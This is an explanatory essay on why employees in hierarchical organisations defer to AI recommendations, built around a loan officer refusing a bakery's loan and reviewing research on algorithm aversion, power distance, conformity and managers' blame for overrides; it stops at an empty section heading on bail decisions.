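# Deference to AI in hierarchical organisations, and decision procedures meant to counteract it

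## What it means to defer to an AI system inside a hierarchy

In many organisations, employees now see an AI system's recommendation before making decisions such as whether to grant a loan or whom to interview. They are usually allowed to disagree with it. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied how often people follow such advice and whether they follow it in the right cases. A smaller part of this research concerns whether people who work under strong authority, or who come from societies that respect it, follow AI systems when they should not, and whether rules about how to reach a decision can prevent this.

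Suppose a junior credit officer at a bank is reviewing a bakery's loan application. The bank's AI system rates the loan as high-risk and recommends refusal. The officer has read the file and doubts the score, because the bakery's takings fell last year when roadworks closed the street for five months, and they have since recovered. The system has no data on roadworks. The bank's rules allow her to approve the loan anyway, but under her manager's process she can accept the score with one click and must write a justification to depart from it. Nobody in the branch has written one this year, and she refuses the loan.

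*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a bank employee who decides on a loan from an AI credit assessment as its example of a partly automated decision. It warns that people might blindly follow computer recommendations because of their "air of rationality or infallibility". An employee who refuses a loan after a high-risk score may be doing that, or she may have sensibly concluded that the score is usually better than her hunches. She may also fear her manager, or have forty files left and no time to write. The bank's records would show the same high-risk score and refused loan in every case.

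### Reliance, deference and trust

Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision follows the AI's advice, whatever the motive. The officer relied on the score completely. If she had approved the loan, her decision would have been an override, which is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

Deference means adopting another's judgement because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which concerns chatbots that display their reasoning, describes deference on hard problems a little differently, as relying on another entity because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. Such reliance can be justified. People let a calculator do their sums, to use the paper's example, and they have excellent evidence that it does sums better than they do. A loan officer has the same kind of evidence, and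 is justified in relying on an AI system's score, if she knows that the score has predicted defaults better than her colleagues have on thousands of similar loans, and she knows nothing special about the file in front of her.

Philosophers have argued about what a person should do when she does know something special. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares two positions. Preemptionists hold that once a person recognises an authority, its judgement should replace her own reasons. On the total-evidence view, which the paper defends, she adds the AI's output to her other evidence and weighs it all together. Critics of preemptionism have long objected that it makes people uncritical, entrenches their beliefs and cuts those beliefs off from the reasons for them. The paper argues that AI makes these problems worse, because the systems are opaque, their authority reinforces itself, and they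 give few signs when they fail. A serious reply is that a poor judge who mixes her own reasons with a better judge's verdict will often be less accurate than if she had simply followed it. Much depends on whether the person has information that the system lacks, as the officer did.

Deferring to a system does not require trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judging a system trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. It cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes staff in organisations who follow a system they distrust because procedure leaves them little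 alternative. So the loan officer may have refused the loan without trusting the score.

### Hierarchy, and whose information settles the matter

In an organisation, a hierarchy is a set of layers in which each layer can direct the one below. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models it as layers of managers above a layer of line workers, with a span of control (roughly, the number of people who report to each manager) at every managerial level. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) treats hierarchy as one of several functions of social relationships, alongside care and transaction, each with its own norms. A boss may give orders to an employee, for example, but not the other way round. According to the paper, researchers still have to find out how far such norms carry over when an AI system fills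 one of the roles.

Societies and organisations differ in power distance, the extent to which their members accept an unequal distribution of power. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed the idea from surveys of IBM employees in different countries between 1967 and 1973, and published it in 1980 as one of his dimensions of national culture. Where power distance is low, subordinates question their superiors more freely and superiors consult them more.

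Cultural tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how strictly people punish departures from them. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto contrasted tight and loose societies in 1968, and the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues compared the tightness of 33 nations in 2011. Power distance bears on whether the credit officer finds it natural that the manager's process outranks her own reading of the file, while tightness bears on what she expects to happen to someone who ignores the way the branch does things. Both are usually measured as averages over large groups, so a country's score is a poor guide to any one officer.

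The officer had the right to approve the loan, but in practice the score determined the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, the gap between the two comes from information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, and she does so when she has studied the options herself and prefers another. When she has not studied them, she approves the proposal because she might well choose something worse on her own, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

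Let E be the probability that the superior informs herself, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The superior's own choice prevails with probability E, and the subordinate's proposal with probability (1 − E) × e. If an AI system takes the subordinate's place, we can set e at 1 because the system produces a recommendation for every file. This is generous, since a recommendation is not the same as good information. A manager who properly examines one file in ten then follows the system's recommendation on the other nine.

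Whether this deference is bad depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the share of the best possible profit that a superior can expect from the subordinate's preferred option. With congruence at 0.8, the bank gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, of the profit from ideal choices, before subtracting the cost of the manager's time. A busy manager could reasonably accept that.

The subordinate in the model is a person with his own interests, who works harder when his proposals are likely to stand. The model's results about incentives therefore do not transfer to software, but its distinction between formal and real authority still applies. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it directly, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that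 a human checkpoint can become ceremonial, and that the person who staffs it may then have to answer for outcomes she could not meaningfully control.

The bakery case complicates Aghion and Tirole's account, in which real authority goes to whoever is well informed. The officer knew more than the system did about the one fact that mattered, but the manager's process kept that fact out of the decision. If hierarchy makes wrong decisions more common, and doesn't merely change who makes them, this is a plausible way for it to happen.

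### How algorithms come to have authority

Clay Shirky introduced the term "algorithmic authority" in 2009. In the excerpts in P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, he defines it as the decision to treat as authoritative a process that extracts value from diverse, untrustworthy sources, with no person vouching for the result. His examples include Google's page ranking and, more loosely, Wikipedia. People come to trust such a process because it produces good results. They then notice that others around them trust it too, and within that group, consulting it comes to count as answering the question.

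Shirky treats authority as a social agreement. *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, a commentary on his post, highlights his remark that an authoritative source is one "you and other members of your reference group trust together", and his point that you are not to blame for being wrong on good authority. The point about blame applies to a bank branch at least as well as to Wikipedia.

In *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig and Nardi (2015) widened that term to cover algorithms' legitimate power to direct human action, as well as to affect which information people consider true. They followed the sociologist Max Weber in treating authority as power that people see as legitimate, without coercion or the threat of violence. Their evidence came from a survey of 510 participants and interviews with 22 Bitcoin users, who preferred the currency's algorithms to banks and governments but still saw a need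 for human judgement.

Unlike Bitcoin users, employees mostly did not choose their algorithm, so a narrower sense of algorithmic authority is more useful for organisations. In this sense, a system has algorithmic authority when others, without evidence about its performance in the case, give it power to direct what people do. Yasseri and colleagues illustrate how an organisation can grant this power with an AI system that recommends how to allocate work. If staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them, the system is an adviser. If the recommendations become default assignments, and anyone who departs from them must justify it, the system has far more influence with no change in its technical capabilities. The credit officer works under a default of this kind.

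People may also grant authority to AI when no rule tells them to. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) tried to measure this propensity to confer authority on algorithms where people might otherwise defer to human experts, which they call "algority". They surveyed 610 people between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students at a university in Milan and recruiting others through contacts. Over 60% were under 26. Respondents answered questions about their trust in automation and then about imagined situations, such as whether they would prefer an AI or a human to judge a criminal case or assess their credit, and whether they would take a navigation system's route or a friend's.

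People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to let the AI decide. The significant correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, and the largest corresponds to about 7% of the variation in people's rankings. The belief that automated systems perform near-perfectly had similarly weak links, with significant correlations from 0.12 to 0.22. Six items on attitudes to authority are the most relevant to hierarchy. Scores on these correlated significantly with only one answer, the one about criminal judgment, where people who valued authority more were slightly less keen on an AI judge (−0.11).

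This is very weak evidence against the idea that respect for authority simply extends to machines. The respondents were mostly young, they imagined themselves as people being assessed rather than as staff with a manager, and their answers affected no actual decision. With so many correlations, one of −0.11 could also be due to chance.

### Aversion, appreciation and the weight of advice

Much of the older research started from the opposite worry, that people ignore algorithms they ought to follow. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's preference for human judgement even when an algorithm is at least as accurate. This preference usually leads to worse forecasts. A meta-analysis of 136 studies, cited in the paper, found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

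"Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In one, 361 participants played admissions officers predicting how well MBA students would do. Before the main task, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made and checked their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus for predicting the performance of ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. People forgave a human forecaster's mistake more readily than the same mistake by the model.

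Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that later writers have read too much into the finding of algorithm aversion, which concerns people who have seen an algorithm err. In the original control conditions, where participants had seen no forecasts, they chose the algorithm more often than the human. Based on their own experiments, Logg and her colleagues coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency, giving the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

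To compare weights they used a standard measure from research on advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that her final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the credit officer puts a customer's safe credit limit at 100 (in thousands), the system advises 140, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 40 between her first figure and the advice, so the weight is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it in full. Moving away from the advice or overshooting it gives a value outside that range, which Logg and her colleagues reset to 0 or 1. When the adviser is a single person picked at random, averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) is generally the most accurate policy, but people tend to move only 30–35% of the way toward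 the advice.

In one of the experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. (The true weight was 164.) Some read that the advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, others that an algorithm had produced it from those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was not. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. Those professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A credit officer has her own estimate and some expertise, so she resembles the people for whom the effect was weakest.

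The weight of advice measures reliance, not whether that reliance improved accuracy. The officer's move from 100 to 130 would have cut her error from 35 to 5 if the right credit limit were 135, but doubled it from 10 to 20 if the right limit were 110. The measure also requires a first estimate, which many workplaces never record.

### Four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

Often the decision is binary, so deference cannot be measured as a distance. A loan officer grants or refuses the loan, the system's advice is right or wrong, and she follows or overrides it.

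| | The AI's advice is right | The AI's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Right decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| She overrides it | Wrong decision (a needless override) | Right decision (she catches the error) |

Over-reliance here means following AI advice that is wrong in the case at hand. Some writers define it by what the person knew, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes it as deferring to an algorithm despite contradictory contextual knowledge or better judgement. If the bakery would have repaid the loan, the credit officer over-relied in both senses. A colleague who refused the same loan without knowing about the roadworks would then have over-relied only in the first sense, and it would be hard to fault her for it.

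A bank that counts only overrides cannot tell good ones from bad. Two officers might each review 100 files, with the system wrong on ten, and each override it ten times. One overrides the ten errors and gets every file right. The other overrides ten sound recommendations, follows the ten bad ones, and gets 80 right. In practice, the results depend on how often the system errs and how well staff can spot its errors. Algorithm aversion leads to needless overrides and algorithmic authority leads to over-reliance, so a bank that simply urges its staff to be more sceptical may reduce over-reliance but increase needless overrides.

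### Explicit structuring

If the bank wanted its decision to take the roadworks into account, it could have the officer write down her view before the score appears, name a person who may overrule the system, and require that person to read her note. Explicit structuring means rules like these, which an organisation sets before a decision to specify who judges, in what order, on what written record, and who may overrule the AI.

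The literature uses several terms for who may decide what. Yasseri and colleagues discuss role design, contestability and decision rights, which they define as the formal allocation of who may decide, approve or overrule. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* uses the term authority and separates it by action, so someone may have permission to propose or recommend but not to approve, stop or escalate. *Behavioural feasible set* borrows the economic term "residual control rights", meaning the right to decide whatever a contract does not cover. None of these terms helps determine whether a rule changes what people do; the credit officer, for example, already had a formal right to overrule the score.

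### Three views of why she did not use it

One view is that respect for authority carries over to AI, so people who readily obey superiors also obey a system that seems authoritative. One way to test this view is to see whether such people follow a wrong score from the system even when no superior will see their decision.

A rival view is that staff follow the AI because of how their superiors reward and blame them, since they get into trouble when they depart from it. This could be tested by checking whether the same officer behaves differently after the bank changes who is held responsible for a bad loan.

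Others hold that AI does not inherit a boss's authority, and that people who respect rank may even discount a machine's advice because the machine has no rank. This view depends on whether the same advice influences the officer less when it comes from the system than when it comes from her manager.

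## The view that respect for authority carries over to AI

According to this view, the credit officer refused the bakery's loan for much the same reason she would have refused it on her manager's orders. She grew up learning not to argue with people above her, and the bank's head office has in effect placed the score above her too, so she doesn't question it.

The mechanism starts with a habit of complying with rank. *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* (2021), a paper on whether cultural values affect how people question biased systems, describes this habit in cultures with high power distance, where people obey the elderly because of their age and superiors because of their titles. They often look down on anyone who argues with a superior or offers a different opinion, and they think a manager weak if she asks her subordinates for advice. Age and title are poor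 guides to who is right about a particular loan. If people comply with position rather than proven competence, an organisation can get them to comply with a new AI system from the day it is installed by giving it a position of authority.

Someone senior also has to endorse the system. Head office does this when it buys and announces the system, puts its score at the top of every file and makes staff explain any departure from it. In *Reckoning with Power*, an article for business leaders with cases from Ghana and São Paulo, Archer (2026) warns that high-power-distance cultures may resist a new technology until senior leaders endorse it. On this account, new software has no rank of its own, and staff may well be suspicious of it until then.

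On this view, overriding an AI system feels like insubordination. An officer who would never tell her manager that he is wrong is just as reluctant to override the system's score, even though the score cannot take offence and nobody else is looking.

The view that respect for authority carries over to AI would explain why people follow advice they can see is wrong, why the same software is received differently in different countries, and why an announcement from the top can increase reliance without making the system more accurate. It also predicts over-reliance in particular. An officer who relies on the score because of its track record should rely on it less when she knows about the roadworks, but one who defers to the system's rank has no such reason to treat files differently, since the rank is the same in all of them.

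### Managers in seven countries

Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026), in *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, tested part of this with 172 managers in seven countries. They gave the managers short written scenarios (vignettes) in which an AI tool advises on a strategic decision and the manager makes it. They wanted to know how far managers' reliance on the tool depends on two national institutions, culture and government.

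Managers in culturally tighter countries relied on the AI more, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. Cerar and colleagues' explanation is close to the carry-over view. They suggest that people in tight cultures internalise "hierarchically defined norms and rules" and learn from a government's approval what the rules favour. Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?*, a summary of the study for a general audience, also lists hierarchies among the things that shape managers' responses to AI advice.

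The endorsement result is the more useful of the two. Tight countries differ from loose ones in many ways, any of which could make managers keener on AI, but those differences less easily explain why an endorsement matters more where norms are stricter. If, to use invented numbers, a government's backing raised reliance by 5 points in a loose country and by 15 in a tight one, the extra 10 points would look like authority passing from an institution to a tool. The second step of the mechanism requires the same transfer, with head office in place of the government.

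But an endorsement also gives managers information. A manager who hears that her government backs AI might infer that officials have examined it, or that her competitors will soon be using it. Either would be a sensible reason to rely on AI more, regardless of the government's authority. Researchers could separate the effects of information and authority by comparing a government's endorsement with one from a body that knows as much but has no power over the manager, such as a university. If both endorsements increased reliance on AI equally in tight cultures, authority would explain little of the effect.

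Another problem is that the study measured tightness, while the carry-over view is about something closer to power distance. In the 33-nation comparison by Gelfand and her colleagues, Norway was fairly tight and Ukraine was the loosest country, but on Hofstede's scale Norway has low power distance and Ukraine has high power distance. A society can be strict about treating people as equals. A Norwegian manager who follows an AI tool because everyone in her industry now does so is conforming to her peers, whether or not a superior is involved.

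The effect of tightness on reliance should therefore depend on what the local norms favour. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* reports an effect in the other direction. Across more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, tightness reduced consumers' preference for AI services with human-like features, apparently because it made them more anxious about social interaction. This does not contradict Cerar and her colleagues, since choosing a chatbot is very different from taking strategic advice, but it does rule out the generalisation that tight cultures like AI.

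Researchers disagree about how to measure tightness. The best-known scale asks people about their own country, for example whether it has many social norms and whether others strongly disapprove of people who behave inappropriately. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* argues that answers to the main measure probably reflect unfounded stereotypes about one's own nation. It adds that people in different societies understand the concept differently, that tightness correlates only weakly with most of the things it should be related to, and that it overlaps with collectivism. If it does overlap, a difference between tight and loose countries could partly be a difference between collectivist and individualist ones.

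The small number of countries is a further problem. The 172 managers come from seven countries, or about 25 per country. That is enough to say something about managers, but tightness is a property of countries, and a pattern across only seven of them could easily be a coincidence. With seven countries, about a quarter of national traits unrelated to tightness would still correlate with it at 0.5 or more in either direction. Wealth, or how long local firms have used AI, could also easily explain the result.

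The managers in the study responded to vignettes, so they had no money at stake and nobody to answer to afterwards. This somewhat supports the carry-over view, because fear of a superior is a less likely explanation for their reliance on the AI. But people who answer questions about an imagined decision may describe what a proper manager would do, and in a tight culture they may take more care to give the proper answer. Because an imagined strategy never succeeds or fails, the study can show that some managers relied on the AI more, but not that they relied on it when they shouldn't have.

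### Respect for authority as a predictor of trust

More direct evidence on power distance comes from *Cultural Antecedents of Trust in AI* (2024), a seminar talk by Abhishek Sheetal, a management researcher at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. He had given a version of it a month earlier at Peking University's HSBC Business School. He began with a puzzle in the survey data, which a division into East and West cannot explain. The university's announcement of the earlier talk, *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024), describes Japan and Korea as the least open to AI innovations, the United States and Australia as moderate, and China as the most trusting of all major economies.

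Sheetal used a deep-learning model, rather than a prior theory, to find which values best predict a country's trust in AI. The model, a neural network with many layers, predicted each country's trust from 554 values held by 153,828 people. The correlation between predicted and actual trust was 0.88, so the predictions accounted for roughly 77% (0.88 squared) of the variation between countries. He then ran a feature importance analysis, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. Respect for authority, a key component of power distance, ranked first among the 554 values.

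The figure of 153,828 people makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Trust in AI is a country-level score here, so the number of countries limits the analysis. In *Cultural antecedents of AI trust and adoption*, a later talk on the same line of research, Zhang (2025) mentions secondary data from 24 countries. With 24 countries and 554 candidate values, we should expect about one value to correlate with trust at 0.6 or more by chance alone. The value with the strongest correlation may therefore matter, or it may rank first by chance.

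The correlation of 0.88 could also mislead because someone's answers to 554 questions about values reveal a good deal about where that person lives. A flexible model trained on people from China could learn to recognise Chinese answers and attach China's trust score to them, without learning anything about why people trust AI. Ruling this out requires testing the model on countries left out of its training data.

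Japan and Korea do not fit the simple claim that people in more hierarchical countries trust AI more, either. Hofstede gave both countries higher power distance scores than the United States and Australia, but people in both trust AI less. The model can still predict their trust well because it also uses 553 other values.

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning-based Quantitative Grounded Theory* (2024), Sheetal treats a model's top predictors as likely explanations that researchers still have to test, and says that the method's results depend on the quality of the data. In an example from the thesis on another topic, a model identified optimism about humanity's future as a predictor of ethical behaviour, and follow-up studies found that encouraging such optimism made people behave more ethically.

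The view therefore depends mostly on the follow-up studies. Sheetal reported four of them at Peking University, some correlational and some experimental, in which higher power distance was associated with greater trust in AI and support for it. Lijun Shirley Zhang of Leeds University Business School presented the research, which by April 2025 had grown to seven studies, with new data from the United States, India, China and Singapore. People were more likely to trust and adopt AI in law enforcement, employment and financial services if they accepted hierarchy more, came from a high-power-distance country, or imagined living in a high-power-distance culture.

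When researchers ask some participants to imagine a hierarchical society and others an equal one, wealth and internet access cannot explain a difference between the two groups, as they could in a comparison between countries. Other explanations are still possible, since participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, and those who imagine a very hierarchical society may picture its corrupt officials as well as its respected ones.

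That last possibility matters because of how Zhang explains the effect. People with higher power distance beliefs trusted AI more because they perceived it to be fairer than human decision-makers. The carry-over view proposes a different mechanism. If people simply extended to AI the respect they have for their superiors, they would have no reason to think it fairer than their superiors. Someone who expects power to be unequal may also expect powerful people to favour their friends, and may like AI because it has no friends to favour.

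Both mechanisms would lead people in hierarchical societies to rely on AI more, but the bank would have to counter them differently. If the officer defers to the score because head office has endorsed it, head office could reduce her deference by announcing that the score is only a suggestion. If she follows it because she thinks it more impartial than her manager, that announcement would have little effect, and evidence that the score is biased would have more.

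### Trust in AI because it is unlike a boss

People find AI impartial even when nobody has mentioned hierarchy. HKUST (2026) describes six experiments by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on how people react to bad news. When AI made a negative decision, people were more likely to accept it as fair and much less inclined to question or appeal it, because they saw AI as less emotional than a human and therefore more impartial. If the bakery's owner reacts the same way, he will complain less about a refusal from the system than about one from the officer.

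*Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of AI authority in a hierarchical society, also gives impartiality a large role. Most earlier research came from places where people are sceptical of AI, so the researchers studied India, where people aspire to it, through 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people. In the survey, 79.2% of respondents indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers concluded that AI in India has what they call AI authority, which is much the same as algorithmic authority.

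Kapania and colleagues saw this authority in four attitudes: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. They regard all four as forms of vulnerability because these attitudes make people tolerate a system's failures. Self-blame fits the carry-over view best. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan and assumes she made a mistake on her form is treating the system as a junior employee might treat a revered boss. She is unlikely to complain, so the bank may never learn about the error.

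However, the researchers did not set out to test whether respect for superiors produces these attitudes, and a survey in one country cannot show that hierarchy is what sets that country apart. An earlier paper, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), suggests other sources. Its respondents described high trust in automation and a strong hope that AI would improve people's social and economic position. Many said that people saw public-sector AI projects as a modern cure for long-standing inefficiencies in how the state delivers resources. According to the paper, AI's reputation as "neutral" and "human-free" made its authority more credible.

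India's experience fits Zhang's fairness explanation at least as well as it fits the carry-over view. Because these are government projects, people may be extending their respect for the state to the software. But they seem to value the software for replacing the state's own clerks and their habits, which does not suggest respect for the clerks' authority.

*Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), an experiment in Singapore, supports the same conclusion. It compared how far people followed fact-check labels from three sources. Participants said they trusted the government most and AI least, but their average adherence was 0.68 for the AI's labels, 0.61 for those from news outlets and 0.58 for the government's. If rank determined whose judgement people adopted, they should have followed the government's labels most. The paper suggests that people see the government more as a provider of information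 than as a checker of it, which would mean that its authority does not extend even to a closely related task.

### Giving a machine a rank

Researchers can also test the second step by giving an AI system a rank. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports an experiment in which people played a game with AI teammates. Some teammates had a high rank, indicated by stars, and others had a low rank, but all were equally competent. Participants trusted the low-ranking human-like agents more.

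Some participants did defer to rank at first. One recalled deciding whom to trust by rank, then later by the situation. Another initially trusted a high-ranking agent because of its stars, but came to find a low-ranking one more trustworthy as the game went on. This suggests that rank can make people trust a system more early on, when they have little else to judge it by, and that its influence fades as they see the system work. That influence may never fade for a credit officer who gets no feedback on the loans she refuses.

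The participants had low power distance, so the result counts less against the carry-over view. The paper allows that people with a high power distance orientation would quickly come to trust automated recommendations if they saw automation as authoritative, but they might not see it that way. *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents*, a paper on shopping, argues by contrast that consumers with high power distance are less accepting of a highly autonomous algorithm that chooses for them, because they have a stronger sense of their own status and the algorithm undermines their sense of being in charge.

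Respect for hierarchy can therefore plausibly lead to either reliance or resistance, depending on whether people rank the AI above or below themselves. A customer who expects to be served may see it as a servant that has overstepped, while a junior officer may see it as speaking for head office. This makes it harder to use the managers in seven countries as evidence for the carry-over view. Managers in a hierarchical culture are supposed to lose face if they take advice from subordinates, and an AI tool on a manager's desk looks more like an assistant than a superior. If they still rely on it more, they must either rank it unusually high or have a reason unrelated to rank.

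A theory that can explain both outcomes needs a way to predict which one will occur. The obvious candidate is whether a superior has endorsed the AI system. Proponents of the carry-over view could predict that people with high power distance will rely on the system less than others do before a superior endorses it, and more afterwards. Archer's warning about resistance implies something like this. Because the prediction could easily fail, confirming it would be informative.

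### Discomfort at disagreeing

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, studied the third step, the feeling that one ought not to contradict the system, using a set-up inspired by research on social conformity. In the most famous conformity experiments, which the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s, a student had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth after several other people, all secretly working with Asch, had given the same wrong answer. Students went along with the group about a third of the time, although people almost never get this task wrong alone.

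In Liel and Zalmanson's version, the wrong answer came from an AI. Across four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small online tasks for pay, sorted simple images that they could classify perfectly without help. Substantial percentages of them followed the AI's wrong recommendations. In an earlier conference paper by Liel and Zalmanson with almost the same title, which covers three studies with 1,085 participants, workers followed clearly wrong advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Even at the highest rate, they rejected the wrong advice nearly three times out of four. They were also more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from another source.

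These studies are useful because the task is easy. Researchers usually explain over-reliance as a belief that the AI knows better or a wish to save effort. Neither explanation works well for someone who can see the right answer at a glance, although a worker in a hurry might still accept a suggestion to save a second. Liel and Zalmanson propose that people also feel normative pressure, which is pressure to conform because algorithms have legitimacy in social and work settings. They measured it as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort accounted for part of the over-reliance.

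This is the best evidence that something like the third step happens at all, but it depends on how workers described their feelings. A worker who has just accepted an answer she could see was wrong may say afterwards that disagreeing would have been uncomfortable, because that explains what she did.

Even if the discomfort came first, it may not have come from rank. The student in Asch's experiment found it hard to contradict people who had no authority over him. A crowd-worker might hesitate because she suspects a trick in the instructions, or because disagreement feels awkward. The studies would be better evidence about hierarchy if the researchers had compared workers who strongly respect authority with workers who don't, and found more discomfort among the first group.

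Conformity also fell when workers thought that their decisions would have a large effect in real life. This is mildly encouraging for a bank, since refusing the bakery a loan matters more than mislabelling a picture. It also suggests that much of the conformity was shallow, and that people may be more willing to let a wrong answer stand when nothing depends on it. An officer who regarded an override as real insubordination would presumably find it no easier to override the AI when the stakes rose, and might find it harder.

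An early version of the research, Liel and Zalmanson's *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), raised the worry that workers would fail to call out biased algorithms in lending, hiring and the courts. Crowd-workers are an imperfect stand-in for the staff who make those decisions. They have no manager nearby, which helps isolate the AI's influence, but they do have a client, who on many platforms can reject their work and refuse to pay for it. A worker who expects the client to check her answers against the AI's has good reason to feel uncomfortable about disagreeing, even if she has no respect for the AI.

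## The view that superiors' rewards and blame explain what staff do

On this view, the credit officer refuses the bakery's loan because of what her manager will do if she approves it and the bakery stops paying. She need not respect the score or feel awkward about contradicting it. If she moved to a branch whose manager asks hard questions about every good customer the bank turns away, she would approve the same loan with the same score.

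The officer's opinion of the system still matters, because she risks less by overriding a score she is certain is wrong than one she merely doubts. But how certain she must be before she overrides a score depends on what her manager rewards and blames her for.

### How sure an employee has to be

Suppose the officer wants only to avoid blame. Let q be the chance, as she sees it, that the AI's advice is wrong. If she overrides advice that was right, her manager gives her an amount of blame Bo, for a failed override. If she follows advice that was wrong, he gives her Bf, for a failed acceptance. Assume for now that nobody blames her when she turns out to be right. Her expected blame is then:

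overriding: (1 − q) × Bo

accepting: q × Bf

She overrides when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when

q > Bo ÷ (Bo + Bf)

If the manager blames both mistakes equally, the threshold is 0.5, so the officer overrides the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If he blames a failed override three times as heavily as the other mistake, the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. An officer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the score is wrong would approve the bakery's loan under the first manager and refuse it under the second. Only the ratio of blame matters, so doubling the blame for both mistakes would make the officer more anxious but wouldn't change her decisions.

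Unequal blame can be reasonable. A bank usually loses more on a loan that defaults than on a good loan it never made, so it should want its staff to be fairly sure before they lend to an applicant scored as high-risk. Blame becomes a problem when it is more unequal than the losses, which can easily happen in lending. If the officer approves the loan and the bakery defaults, the file shows her name, the score and the loss. If she refuses it and the bakery would have repaid, nobody finds out. Suppose the manager would blame both mistakes equally but notices only one wrong refusal in ten. Then the threshold for approving the loan is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), so the officer has to be 91% sure that the score is wrong.

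Cultural tightness could work through the same formula, since stricter punishment for departing from usual practice in effect raises Bo. Some of what looks like internalised respect for authority in tight countries may be staff correctly expecting to be punished.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a similar idea in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They argue that a decision-maker may treat an algorithm's recommendation as the default and be reluctant to do anything else, like a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from recommended procedure. This reluctance affects the decision in addition to whatever the doctor learns from the algorithm.

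### Managers who paid less for overrides

Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) and a press release on ResponseSource describe a laboratory experiment that tested whether superiors assign blame this way. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, who study operations management at two German business schools, had a model produce a recommendation. A decision-maker then followed it or used her own judgement, and a manager decided her bonus. The researchers varied whether the manager could see all the recommendations, one or none.

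Managers paid lower bonuses to people who went against the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better result. According to the press release, decision-makers responded by following the AI even when they knew better, and their decisions got worse. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research, reports that managers were especially likely to penalise people for going against the AI when the decision ended badly.

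The formula above applies when a successful override brings no blame. If the manager also gives her blame Bs for overriding correctly, the threshold rises to Bo ÷ (Bo + Bf − Bs). With Bo at 3, Bf at 1 and Bs at 0.5, she has to be 86% sure that the AI is wrong. Once Bs reaches 1, she never overrides, because overriding correctly brings at least as much blame as following the AI when it is wrong.

A manager might have a reason to punish someone for a good decision, though doing so seems perverse. If an employee ignores a system that is usually right and things turn out well, a manager who doesn't know why she ignored it may put the result down to luck and pay her as if she had made a bad bet. An officer who could show him the roadworks and the recovered takings would be in a better position. This fits the researchers' advice that organisations should give managers better ways to judge the reasons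 for an override.

The experiment is the most direct evidence here for the blame view, because it covers both the managers' punishment and the employees' response to it. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge, because the press release doesn't give the number of participants, the size of the bonus cuts or, most importantly, a comparison between managers who saw the recommendations and managers who didn't. If managers who didn't see them cut the same people's bonuses just as much, the cuts were punishment for something other than disobeying the AI.

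### Bail decisions in Kentucky

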